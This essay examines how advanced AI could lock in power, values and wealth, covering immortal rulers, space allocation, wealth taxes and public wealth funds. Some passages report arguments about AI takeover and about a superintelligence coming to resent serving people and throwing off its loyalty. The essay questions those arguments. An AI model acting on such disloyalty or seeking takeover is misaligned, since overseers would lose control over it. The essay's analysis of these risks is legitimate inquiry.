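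Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both widespread and undetected. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that an AI system capable of running a state would stay loyal.

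### Longer lives and chosen heirs

If people did learn to make AI loyal, they might also stop handing over power to successors they don't know. MacAskill suggests that AI-driven medicine could end ageing, or that people could live on as digital minds. The Florentine families of 1427 have had to pass on their property about twenty times, but an owner who didn't die would never have to. A ruler who expected to live for thousands of years would also have a selfish reason to secure power for that long, even if they didn't care about any cause.

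People who did choose to have successors could decide what those successors wanted. MacAskill expects most new beings to be AI systems, whose makers would choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then create a population that sincerely approved of the regime. The dictator would not need to watch everybody, so the earlier estimates of surveillance costs, though already low, might be too high.

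People might also change themselves. A believer could make themselves unable to doubt their faith, and a party member could do the same with the party's beliefs to prove their loyalty.

New inventions would become less of a threat as society approached technological maturity, when it would have discovered nearly everything there is to discover. Nobody knows how far away that is. Finnveden and co-authors think a dominant institution could be safe from new inventions long before then, because it could use any new weapon itself and would start far ahead of everyone else.

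MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, though he is not certain that any of this will happen. The estimate is his personal judgement, not the output of a model.

### Could several powers freeze in place?

The distribution of power could stop changing even if no single actor were dominant. This could happen, for example, under defence dominance, where holding territory or resources is much easier than seizing them.

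Suppose an attacker needs a hundred times as much force as a defender, and every power spends the same share of its resources on weapons. A power with 1% of the world's resources could hold out against all the others combined, which would have only 99 times as much force. If an attacker needed just ten times as much force, a power would need about 9% of the total to be equally safe. Dozens of powers might keep their places forever in the first case, but at most 11 in the second.

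Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until somebody invented a way to overcome them. MacAskill thinks space could be different, because distant star systems might be very hard to conquer and, at technological maturity, nobody would invent a new way to attack them. If so, the first division of the stars could matter more than anything that happened afterwards. The most powerful groups at the time would own nearly everything if whoever arrived first could keep what they found, and an auction would favour the richest.

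Settling other star systems could happen sooner than it sounds. MacAskill estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours. Each spacecraft could carry an AI system and the tiny robots needed to build an industry on arrival.

Owners could still trade, so a patient owner might slowly buy stars from a spendthrift. But anyone who received no stars in the first division would have nothing to trade and no labour that anyone wanted to buy.

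Rivals could also agree to fix the balance of power between them. MacAskill suggests treaties enforced by AI, which would let a rising power make a promise that its rival could believe. Solving this commitment problem could prevent a war, but the same technology might then keep both powers in place indefinitely.

### Would competition keep things moving?

Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), doubts that competition between societies would end as easily as ageing or natural disasters, and admits that his earlier discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks competition could still end if one power pulled far ahead, if the major powers divided up the galaxy, or if defence became much easier than attack, but he isn't confident in any of these possibilities.

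Karnofsky also argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because an open society can choose it at any point but can't undo it afterward. If an open society had a 0.1% chance of choosing lock-in each year, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years and would almost certainly do so within ten thousand.

That conclusion depends on the yearly chance staying the same. Just as rulers might reach lock-in escape velocity, an open society might make itself safer from lock-in each century and could then have a good chance of staying open forever.

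The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he argues that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it "consistently rots". He also argues that immortality doesn't let anybody take over the world. He thinks one AI system would have to leap far ahead of all the others very quickly to do that, which he considers unlikely.

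Software is a stronger comparison than firms and nations, which have to keep replacing their human staff and can't consult an unchanged copy of their founders. An old program usually fails because the systems around it have changed, even if its code is intact, and an old set of goals might have the same problem. Hanson's doubts about a takeover seem stronger still, since Finnveden and co-authors assume that their institution is already dominant.

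Hanson does think competition could eventually stop values from changing. Values that helped their holders survive and spread would become more common until few others were left. Karnofsky describes a similar future in which the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings fill most of the galaxy and do little except compete for resources. Nobody would rule such a world or choose its values, but its future would be fairly predictable.

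A strong central authority could limit this competition and give people time to think about what they value. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* favours something like this, but Hanson warns that an authority with that much power could impose its own values, perhaps much sooner than competition would.

### How fixed power and fixed values support each other

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent. Pope Innocent III began a crusade in 1209 to eliminate the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. A ruler with advanced AI could also choose the values of every new mind, and would have no rivals whose success might raise doubts about those values.

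Fixed values can protect rulers in turn. Soldiers who value obedience above everything else won't stage a coup. If everybody is certain that children have a right to inherit their parents' wealth, rich families need fewer guards to keep theirs. Those families might just have happened to be rich when the belief became impossible to change, without having promoted it.

Power could be locked in while values kept changing. An immortal ruler with a perfectly loyal army could start out as a nationalist, convert to a religion three centuries later and eventually abandon both. Nobody could remove this ruler or predict what the ruler would come to want. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might reflect at length or even give up power, but thinks long reflection would be less likely because dictators never have to listen to anybody who disagrees.

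Values could also be locked in without a ruler. Suppose parents everywhere design their children to share their moral views, and social pressure leads adults to make themselves unable to doubt their own. Elections might continue and fortunes might change hands, but every party and billionaire would hold the views that were popular when the technology arrived. If this had happened in 1700, many societies might have permanently accepted slavery. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, MacAskill warned against locking in even today's best guesses, because they may contain errors that nobody can see yet.

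### Would today's owners keep anything?

A fixed order might not include the people who expect to be at the top of it. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, the blogger Fernando Borretti argues that once machines do all the work, rich owners have no function. The state enforces the law, while the owners merely hold documents entitling them to the profits. In a serious war, the state would want their factories, and they would have no army to stop it. The public, having already lost its work, would hardly defend them.

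Borretti thinks the rich have much less political power than people suppose, contrary to the objection that they already control the state. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon partly supports this view, though courts gave the company some protection and its owners kept their shares.

Borretti then argues that the state's human leaders would lose power too. Governments that let AI make military decisions could respond to an attack before a human leader had woken up, so they would tend to defeat governments that waited for a human to decide. Officials would eventually do little more than approve what their machines recommended.

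The pressure to hand over decisions comes from rivalry. A dominant institution could wait for its leaders to wake up, and so could a country whose defences could survive a surprise attack. A government might seize private factories even if it had no enemies, but that would only replace one set of owners with another. The new owners could be just as hard to remove, so the possibility of seizure is a stronger objection to the idea that today's fortunes will keep their rank than to lock-in itself.

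Borretti also finds it absurd that a mind far greater than ours would serve us forever. He argues that such a machine would see its loyalty as an injury to repair. His argument may assume that the machine would resent serving people as a person would. An AI system built with no ambition except to serve people might not want to change. The agents in Anthropic's review showed no sign of other ambitions, but they were far less capable than the machines Borretti has in mind.

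Ownership of a company or a star is a record that other people agree to respect, and a stronger force can ignore it, as the Spanish did when they took the Aztecs' gold. But an AI system that could enforce a constitution for a million years could also enforce a share register. Today's claims might survive simply because the officials and executives who wrote the system's instructions owned shares. If a government seized the factories before anyone wrote those instructions, it would have little reason to include the previous owners' claims in them.

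## What could keep wealth and position open to others?

In *Open Thread 415*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people with no way to move up might still live very well if those above them were even slightly generous. If the economy grew a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market today would become $2.5 million, and people without savings could stay as well off as they are now if 1% of all wealth went to them. If people settled the solar system and the economy grew a millionfold, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of their income through charity and 25% through government.

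Laine made a similar calculation for the whole world. If American billionaires spent 1% of their wealth on people abroad, their fortunes would have to double 16 times before that 1% could give everyone on Earth $500,000. That would take about 560 years at 2% annual growth, or 61 years at 20%. Laine wanted to set poverty aside and focus on a different danger, a society that nobody without capital could change.

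These sums would buy less than people might expect, because the price of anything machines can't make more of would rise too. If everyone became a hundred times richer, a flat in central London might well cost a hundred times as much. In his reply to Laine on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects the prices of land on Earth and authentic old artworks to soar for this reason. He also accepts that people who lose their jobs early could have a very bad time before the growth arrives, perhaps for longer than their savings last.

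Some of the people getting rich from AI have promised to give most of their money away. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). Common Dreams' *Public Warning* reports that each was worth about $20 billion when the company sold its shares in November, so the pledges would come to about $112 billion. That is a very large sum for a charity, but it is about $14 for each person in the world. Each founder would keep about $4 billion and have a say in who received the donations.

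Amodei has promised 10% of his wealth to people less fortunate. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander jokes that the worst outcome for his readers is therefore owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. This assumes that the promise will still be kept when people reach those galaxies. If there were a 1% chance each year that donors or their heirs lost interest, the payments would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century, and people with no leverage could do nothing to restart them if they stopped.

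### Would secure rulers be kind?

In August 2026, two writers on AI risk published a debate about what people would do with unchallenged control of a superintelligent AI. They still disagreed after spending about a month revising their statements in response to each other's.

The pessimist argued that people have usually suffered more the less power they had over their rulers. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well while his officials brutalised the Congolese. Leopold at least needed the Congolese to collect rubber, whereas the early United States had little need for Native Americans' labour and drove them off their land. A ruler rich enough to be generous might also prefer to spend the money on new creatures designed to be better company than we are. And if several rulers were competing, those who spent least on the public would have the most left to spend on competing.

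The optimist replied that most cruel rulers were greedy, frightened or badly informed. Russian nobles, for example, kept their serfs because freeing them would have ruined the nobles. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear and no need for anyone's labour, and could make everyone richer than a king just by asking it to. The optimist expected most such rulers to become kinder over decades of safety and honest advice, and put the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1–10%.

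The optimist is probably right that most of the cruelty came from wanting resources. Leopold wanted rubber and the American settlers wanted land, and a ruler with self-building factories might want neither badly enough to hurt anyone. But people would still take up land and energy that the ruler could use for something else, much as Native Americans lived on land the settlers wanted.

The claim that rulers improve once their power is secure has less support. One critic compared such a ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and never faces a difficulty they didn't choose. The child might grow up well, but nobody would count on it. People often reflect on how they live because something has gone wrong, and an all-powerful ruler could always ask for a distraction instead.

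A ruler with endless time might still never think things through, because they could choose to become permanently content first. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that the ruler asks the AI for help in becoming a better person, and a 1% chance that the ruler asks it to make them permanently content as they are. The request for contentment would come first about ten times in eleven.

Nobody can test any of this, because no ruler has ever been that secure, and the optimist admits to being very unsure. Both writers would prefer AI that follows human morality, or no superintelligence at all. The optimist defends a single ruler mainly because the alternative might be millions of people with AI that can invent new weapons, but that danger does little to show that the ruler would be kind.

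Even a reliably kind ruler would leave everyone else dependent. If the economy grew a hundredfold and 1% of it went to the public, people could live as they do now, but somebody else would control the other 99% and decide whether the payments continued. Alexander largely agrees, saying that coups and oligarchy are serious dangers but threaten democracy and freedom more than anyone's standard of living.

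Laws could make sharing depend less on kindness. They can spread income, ownership or political power, but a law that spreads one may not spread the others.

### Taxing large fortunes

AI companies have themselves proposed higher taxes on capital. In an April 2026 policy document quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI suggested that governments could raise taxes on large capital gains, corporate income and lasting profits from AI, and look into taxing automated labour. Amodei called for progressive taxation in a January essay, according to Fortune (2026). In June he suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to a later Fortune article (2026).

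Amodei also warned billionaires who dislike such taxes that if they don't support a good version, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob", as quoted in Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. Earl Grey gave a similar reason for extending the vote in 1832. Neither argument would persuade an owner whose machines could hold off the mob.

A tax's effect on the distribution of wealth depends on what happens to the money. Suppose the four island families, with fortunes of 1, 2, 10 and 100, all earn the same return, and the council taxes their wealth at 2% a year and divides the proceeds equally among them. If every family reinvests what it receives, after a century the richest family's share of the total falls from 88% to about 33%, and the poorest family's rises from 1% to about 22%, though the families still rank in the same order. If they spent the payments instead, the tax would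 still spread income, but each family would lose 2% of its wealth to it every year, so their shares of wealth would never change.

Alexander thinks heavy taxation is quite likely if government stays democratic, for much the same reasons as Trammell and Patel. If taxes kept the return on wealth below the growth rate of the economy, he argues, everyone would end up equal. Such taxes could slow growth, since owners who expect to lose part of their capital every year may save less. A country with strong rivals might not accept that.

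Owners can also avoid a wealth tax by moving away. In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. Supporters expected it to raise $100 billion over five years. A Stanford University study cited by CBS News found that billionaires who had already left had taken about $540 billion with them, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth. It also found that the tax might raise only about $30 billion. Departures can't explain the whole difference between the two estimates, because a 5% tax on the remaining $1.26 trillion would still raise about $63 billion. Other economists, including Acemoglu, supported the tax and pointed out that venture funding in California had grown since the proposal.

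Voters rejected the tax by 52% to 48%. According to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, its opponents outspent its supporters by ten to one, and one committee alone raised more than $333 million, about 1% of the tax's expected revenue on the Stanford estimate. Money may not have decided the result, since the Democratic governor and the state's medical and teachers' associations also opposed the tax. But if a few rich people can fight a tax for a hundredth of what it would cost them, they will usually think it worth trying.

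A national tax would be harder to avoid than a state one. A government can also tax property that can't be moved, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing both data centres and wealth. An owner can't move a finished data centre but can build the next one abroad. Governments could prevent this by agreeing on a common rate, though each would be tempted to undercut the others.

Inheritance taxes avoid some of these difficulties because they apply only once a generation. A 40% tax paid every thirty years takes about as much as an annual tax of 1.7%. It might affect saving less than an annual tax would, since many people save for their own use. But an inheritance tax depends on owners dying. If they lived for three hundred years, the same tax would equal less than 0.2% a year, and if medicine ended ageing, it might hardly ever apply.

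Governments could make very rich people spend at least 5% of their assets every year, as American foundations typically must. A private fortune that earned 20% a year and spent only the minimum would grow by 15% a year. After fifty years it would be about 28% as large as a fortune that started at the same size but was exempt and reinvested 90% of its income. The rule might not spread wealth, however, because an owner could meet it by buying a yacht that robots had built, and the payment would go to whoever owned the robots. Requiring owners to give the money away would do more for people without capital, though owners would still choose who received it.

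### Giving everyone a share

A government could also give people a share of the capital. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots", so more people need to own them. It quotes OpenAI's proposal for a Public Wealth Fund that would include citizens with no investments of their own. According to The Decoder, the fund would pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

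Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further. In June he released the text of a bill for a sovereign wealth fund that would pay dividends and help pay for housing and other public needs, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports. Large AI companies would have to give the fund half their equity in a single transfer. If the law applied to Anthropic at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its share sale, the fund would receive stock worth about $2,200 for every American.

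The fund would also get votes and seats on company boards, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the Congressional Research Service. A seven-member commission would oversee the fund. This could be a check on the companies, but anyone who controlled the commission could influence all of them at once. A fund without votes would avoid that danger but leave the founders in charge. The research service warns that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional.

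Large public holdings could also make a government behave like an oil state that doesn't need its citizens' work. A fund that had to pay its returns straight to citizens would leave officials less money to spend as they liked, as long as nobody could change the rule.

The American government has already begun buying shares, with no law specifying who should benefit. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that it did so without approval from Congress. An analyst at the Cato Institute objects that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee but now has a stake in some of the teams. It might, for example, be more lenient with an AI company it partly owned. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, describes talks in which OpenAI raised the possibility of giving the government 5% of the company.

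In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares, if stockholders approve, to a new Public Benefit Fund that it will control. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If each 50% rise is measured from the last, the fund could hold 27% of the shares once the company's value has grown a hundredfold. The money might go to charities or directly to particular groups of people, and Anthropic says that none of the shares will pay for lobbying or political giving.

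However, Anthropic owns the entire fund, and the increases are at the board's discretion. The fund could spread a great deal of income, but the public would have no ownership of the fund and no vote on how it is used.

Individual investment accounts would give people wealth of their own. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's economic policy framework proposes one for every child at birth. An account that started with $1,000 and earned 20% a year would hold about $26,600 after eighteen years. But if the whole economy grew as quickly, the account would be no larger a share of total wealth than at the start. Whether people keep the account also matters more than its size, and a family without wages might have to sell it to pay the rent.

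Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now favours "universal basic compute", according to Axios. People would receive access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed cash payment. They could use their share to run a business or rent it to a company, and it would become more valuable as AI improved. The share would have to be a claim on whatever computers were running at the time, because today's chips lose value quickly. People would still depend on the company that ran the data centre, which could cut them off. As each share became more capable, governments would also have to take more seriously the danger of somebody using it to design a weapon.

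### Keeping firms and people in the running

Competition policy could limit power within the economy. Regulators could block mergers between AI companies, or require the owners of leading models to sell access to rivals on the same terms as to their own products. A start-up would be safer from a supplier that wanted to take over its market, and no single company could cut off a whole country from AI. These measures would spread ownership mainly among people who already have capital, and would do little for anyone who still couldn't afford to rent AI. More competition between developers could also push them to release systems before testing them properly.

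Another approach is to build AI that makes people more useful. A tool that helps nurses diagnose patients leaves them with wages and labour they can withhold, whereas a dividend provides only income. Governments could subsidise such tools or reward firms for keeping their staff. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes incentives for firms that retain workers and move them to new jobs, and says this can buy time.

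Keeping people in jobs that AI does better alone might not achieve very much. Suppose a hospital can treat 100 patients a day with nurses and AI together, or 150 with AI alone. Keeping the nurses means 50 fewer treatments a day, and the gap grows as the AI improves. A rich country could decide to accept that loss, but an army or an exporter with foreign rivals might not be able to. Once the AI works better alone, the nurses' jobs also depend on a subsidy, so a strike would no longer do the hospital much harm. Amodei has suggested that companies might be able to keep paying people long after their work has lost its economic value, but those people would have hardly any leverage.

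Alexander would concentrate on political power. He suggests the government check whether companies instruct their AI to obey the company or the government when the two conflict. If the systems put an elected government first, no company could use them to overthrow it, and voters could then tax as they pleased. But the instruction would have to define the government. An AI that obeyed any order from a president would make a coup by the president easier, while one that also recognised the courts and Congress might prevent it.

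### Could people sell their share of the stars?

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the arrival of AGI goes well, ends with an epilogue in which people hold permanent claims to resources in space. They can trade these claims for assets on Earth, so people who were wealthy before AGI buy up other people's galaxies and end up in control. Everyone else forms an underclass, though a rich one by 2026 standards. The epilogue presents this as a tolerable drawback of an otherwise wonderful future.

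A critic who would gladly accept most of that future objected to this part. Extra mansions soon stop being worth much, but extra energy might keep a person or a digital mind alive for longer. If so, somebody with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as somebody with one. Both would live almost unimaginably long, but the difference would stem from who happened to be rich in the decade AGI arrived.

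The critic proposes that everyone get a share that they can't sell, borrow against or lease for a thousand years. The law already restricts some property this way. Americans can't sign away their future Social Security benefits, and many countries ban the sale of organs. In the 1990s, by contrast, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies and allowed them to sell the vouchers. Most people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the industry.

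A ban on sales would force people to keep a galaxy they will never visit, even if they would rather have a house by the sea. The plan's supplement suggests a waiting period before people can sell, which would protect them from a hasty bargain and still let them choose. But if most people eventually wanted to sell, a waiting period would only delay the concentration of ownership.

The ban may also protect less than it seems to. A galaxy is worth little to somebody without a spacecraft, and the owners of spacecraft could charge for their use. The claim holder might be like the landlord who rented a field to a factory and got 12 of the 100 it earned. But a landlord who can't sell still owns the field when the lease runs out, and can at least ask for better terms then.

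Another possibility is to leave most of space unclaimed at first. The supplement raises the idea of distributing 10% of resources immediately, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. The critic would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and each further shell of 1,000 light-years later, through some future competition or civic process. If stars were evenly spread, the first allocation would cover only a thousandth of the space within 10,000 light-years, so later generations could correct many mistakes. But they would have to be able to stop the first owners from taking the rest, which is least certain if those owners built all the ships.

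The argument about sales also matters for behaviour today. If people believe that everyone will keep whatever they hold when AGI arrives, they have a reason to grab as much as they can and to oppose any safety measure that might delay them. The supplement acknowledges a version of this problem, and its epilogue mentions giving 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically. The critic suspects that people would find ways to look altruistic and most would accumulate property anyway. A promise that most of space will stay open would leave them less to gain from grabbing property early.

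### Acting while people have leverage

All these rules would be easier to win while owners and governments still need people's work. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, thinks politics is already too slow. He warns that AI could go from an amusing toy to the equal of "a country of geniuses" in the years it can take Congress to act, and worries that current measures are at least a year behind.

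Alexander would rather make sure government stays democratic, and leave taxation to later voters, than push for a wealth tax now. Powerful politicians have fought for one for years and lost, he says, and a few more campaigners would make no difference. Later voters might well be keener on it, since labour-replacing AI would end most people's hope of becoming rich themselves.

California shows how waiting can make wealth harder to tax. The same voters who rejected the billionaire tax narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans the state from taxing people's financial assets in future. State legislators can't override the ban, so anyone who wants such a tax will have to win another statewide vote. Asset owners used this election to entrench their position in case they lost a later one.

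The AI industry has also been spending on national politics. Two campaign groups quoted by Common Dreams, both of which want to tax billionaires, count about $79 million across 68 congressional contests in 2026. The New York Times looked at 95 of the industry's advertisements and found that only seven mentioned AI. The spending is small for American elections, but it is more likely to grow than shrink now that so many people in the industry have become rich.

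Anthropic's framework ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. It proposes accounts for newborns, wage insurance and training subsidies when unemployment is around 5%, larger unemployment benefits at around 10%, and new taxes, basic income and AI wealth funds only once unemployment passes its historic highs. This sequence is sensible if the purpose is to avoid paying for a crisis that never comes. But by the time unemployment is that high, many of the people who would need the redistribution would have lost much of their power to demand it.

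A legislature could get around this by passing the tax now and having it start automatically, for instance if labour's share of income fell below 40%. Owners who thought such a fall unlikely would have little reason to fight the tax, and those who thought it likely could hardly say the tax was unnecessary. They could still try to repeal the law once it began to cost them money.

A promise to share future profits is easy to make when large profits seem unlikely, and OpenAI's history suggests that such a promise might be dropped once they seem likely. OpenAI capped its early investors' returns at a hundred times what they had put in, and any further profit was to go to a nonprofit. At the end of 2024, when the company looked far more likely to reach that cap, it announced a plan to restructure, and one investor said there was a lot of talk of removing the cap.

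So far, governments have enacted only modest measures. In November, voters in Washington upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, Colorado adopted an 8.4% rate on income above the same level, and Californians extended an existing tax on high incomes. These taxes apply to annual income, so none directly reduces a fortune that its owner leaves invested. The proposed national wealth funds have not been enacted. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company has followed up its own proposals with grants to 14 outside projects.

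### Equality as a form of lock-in

If people passed a rule that wealth must stay equal forever, and built AI that could enforce it, that would also be lock-in under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, since far fewer distributions of wealth would remain possible. It might be a good kind of lock-in, but the people who wrote the rule would be deciding for everyone who came after them, based on what seemed fair at the time.

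A plan to give every person an equal share of wealth would have to define who counts as a person. If digital minds count, somebody could make copies of themselves and collect a share for each. In a population of ten billion, a person who made ten billion copies would control half of everything. The rule could treat all the copies as one person, but after a century of separate lives they might have little in common. Alexander points out that a basic income raises the same problem with children, because some authority would have to limit how many a person could have at public expense.

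Equal payments would not keep people equal. Somebody who saved their payment for fifty years at 18% a year would have about 3,900 times the original sum, and a newcomer who received that original sum would be too far behind to catch up. Alexander thinks the gap between generations could matter more in the long run than the gap between today's rich and poor. To prevent this gap, the authority would have to keep taking from older savers and giving to newcomers as long as newcomers kept arriving.

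An authority strong enough to equalise wealth would have more power than any citizen. Citizens might all own the same amount, while the few people who could rewrite the AI's instructions held a position nobody else could reach.

The rule could instead be open to amendment, but then a later majority might abolish it. With a 5% chance of abolition in each generation, the rule would have about a 36% chance of surviving twenty generations. Requiring unanimous consent to change the rule would make it much safer from the rich, but also much harder to correct. One compromise would be to make only a few things permanent, such as the right to vote and a basic share that nobody can sell, and let each generation decide the rest. Somebody would still have to enforce the permanent part without adding to it.
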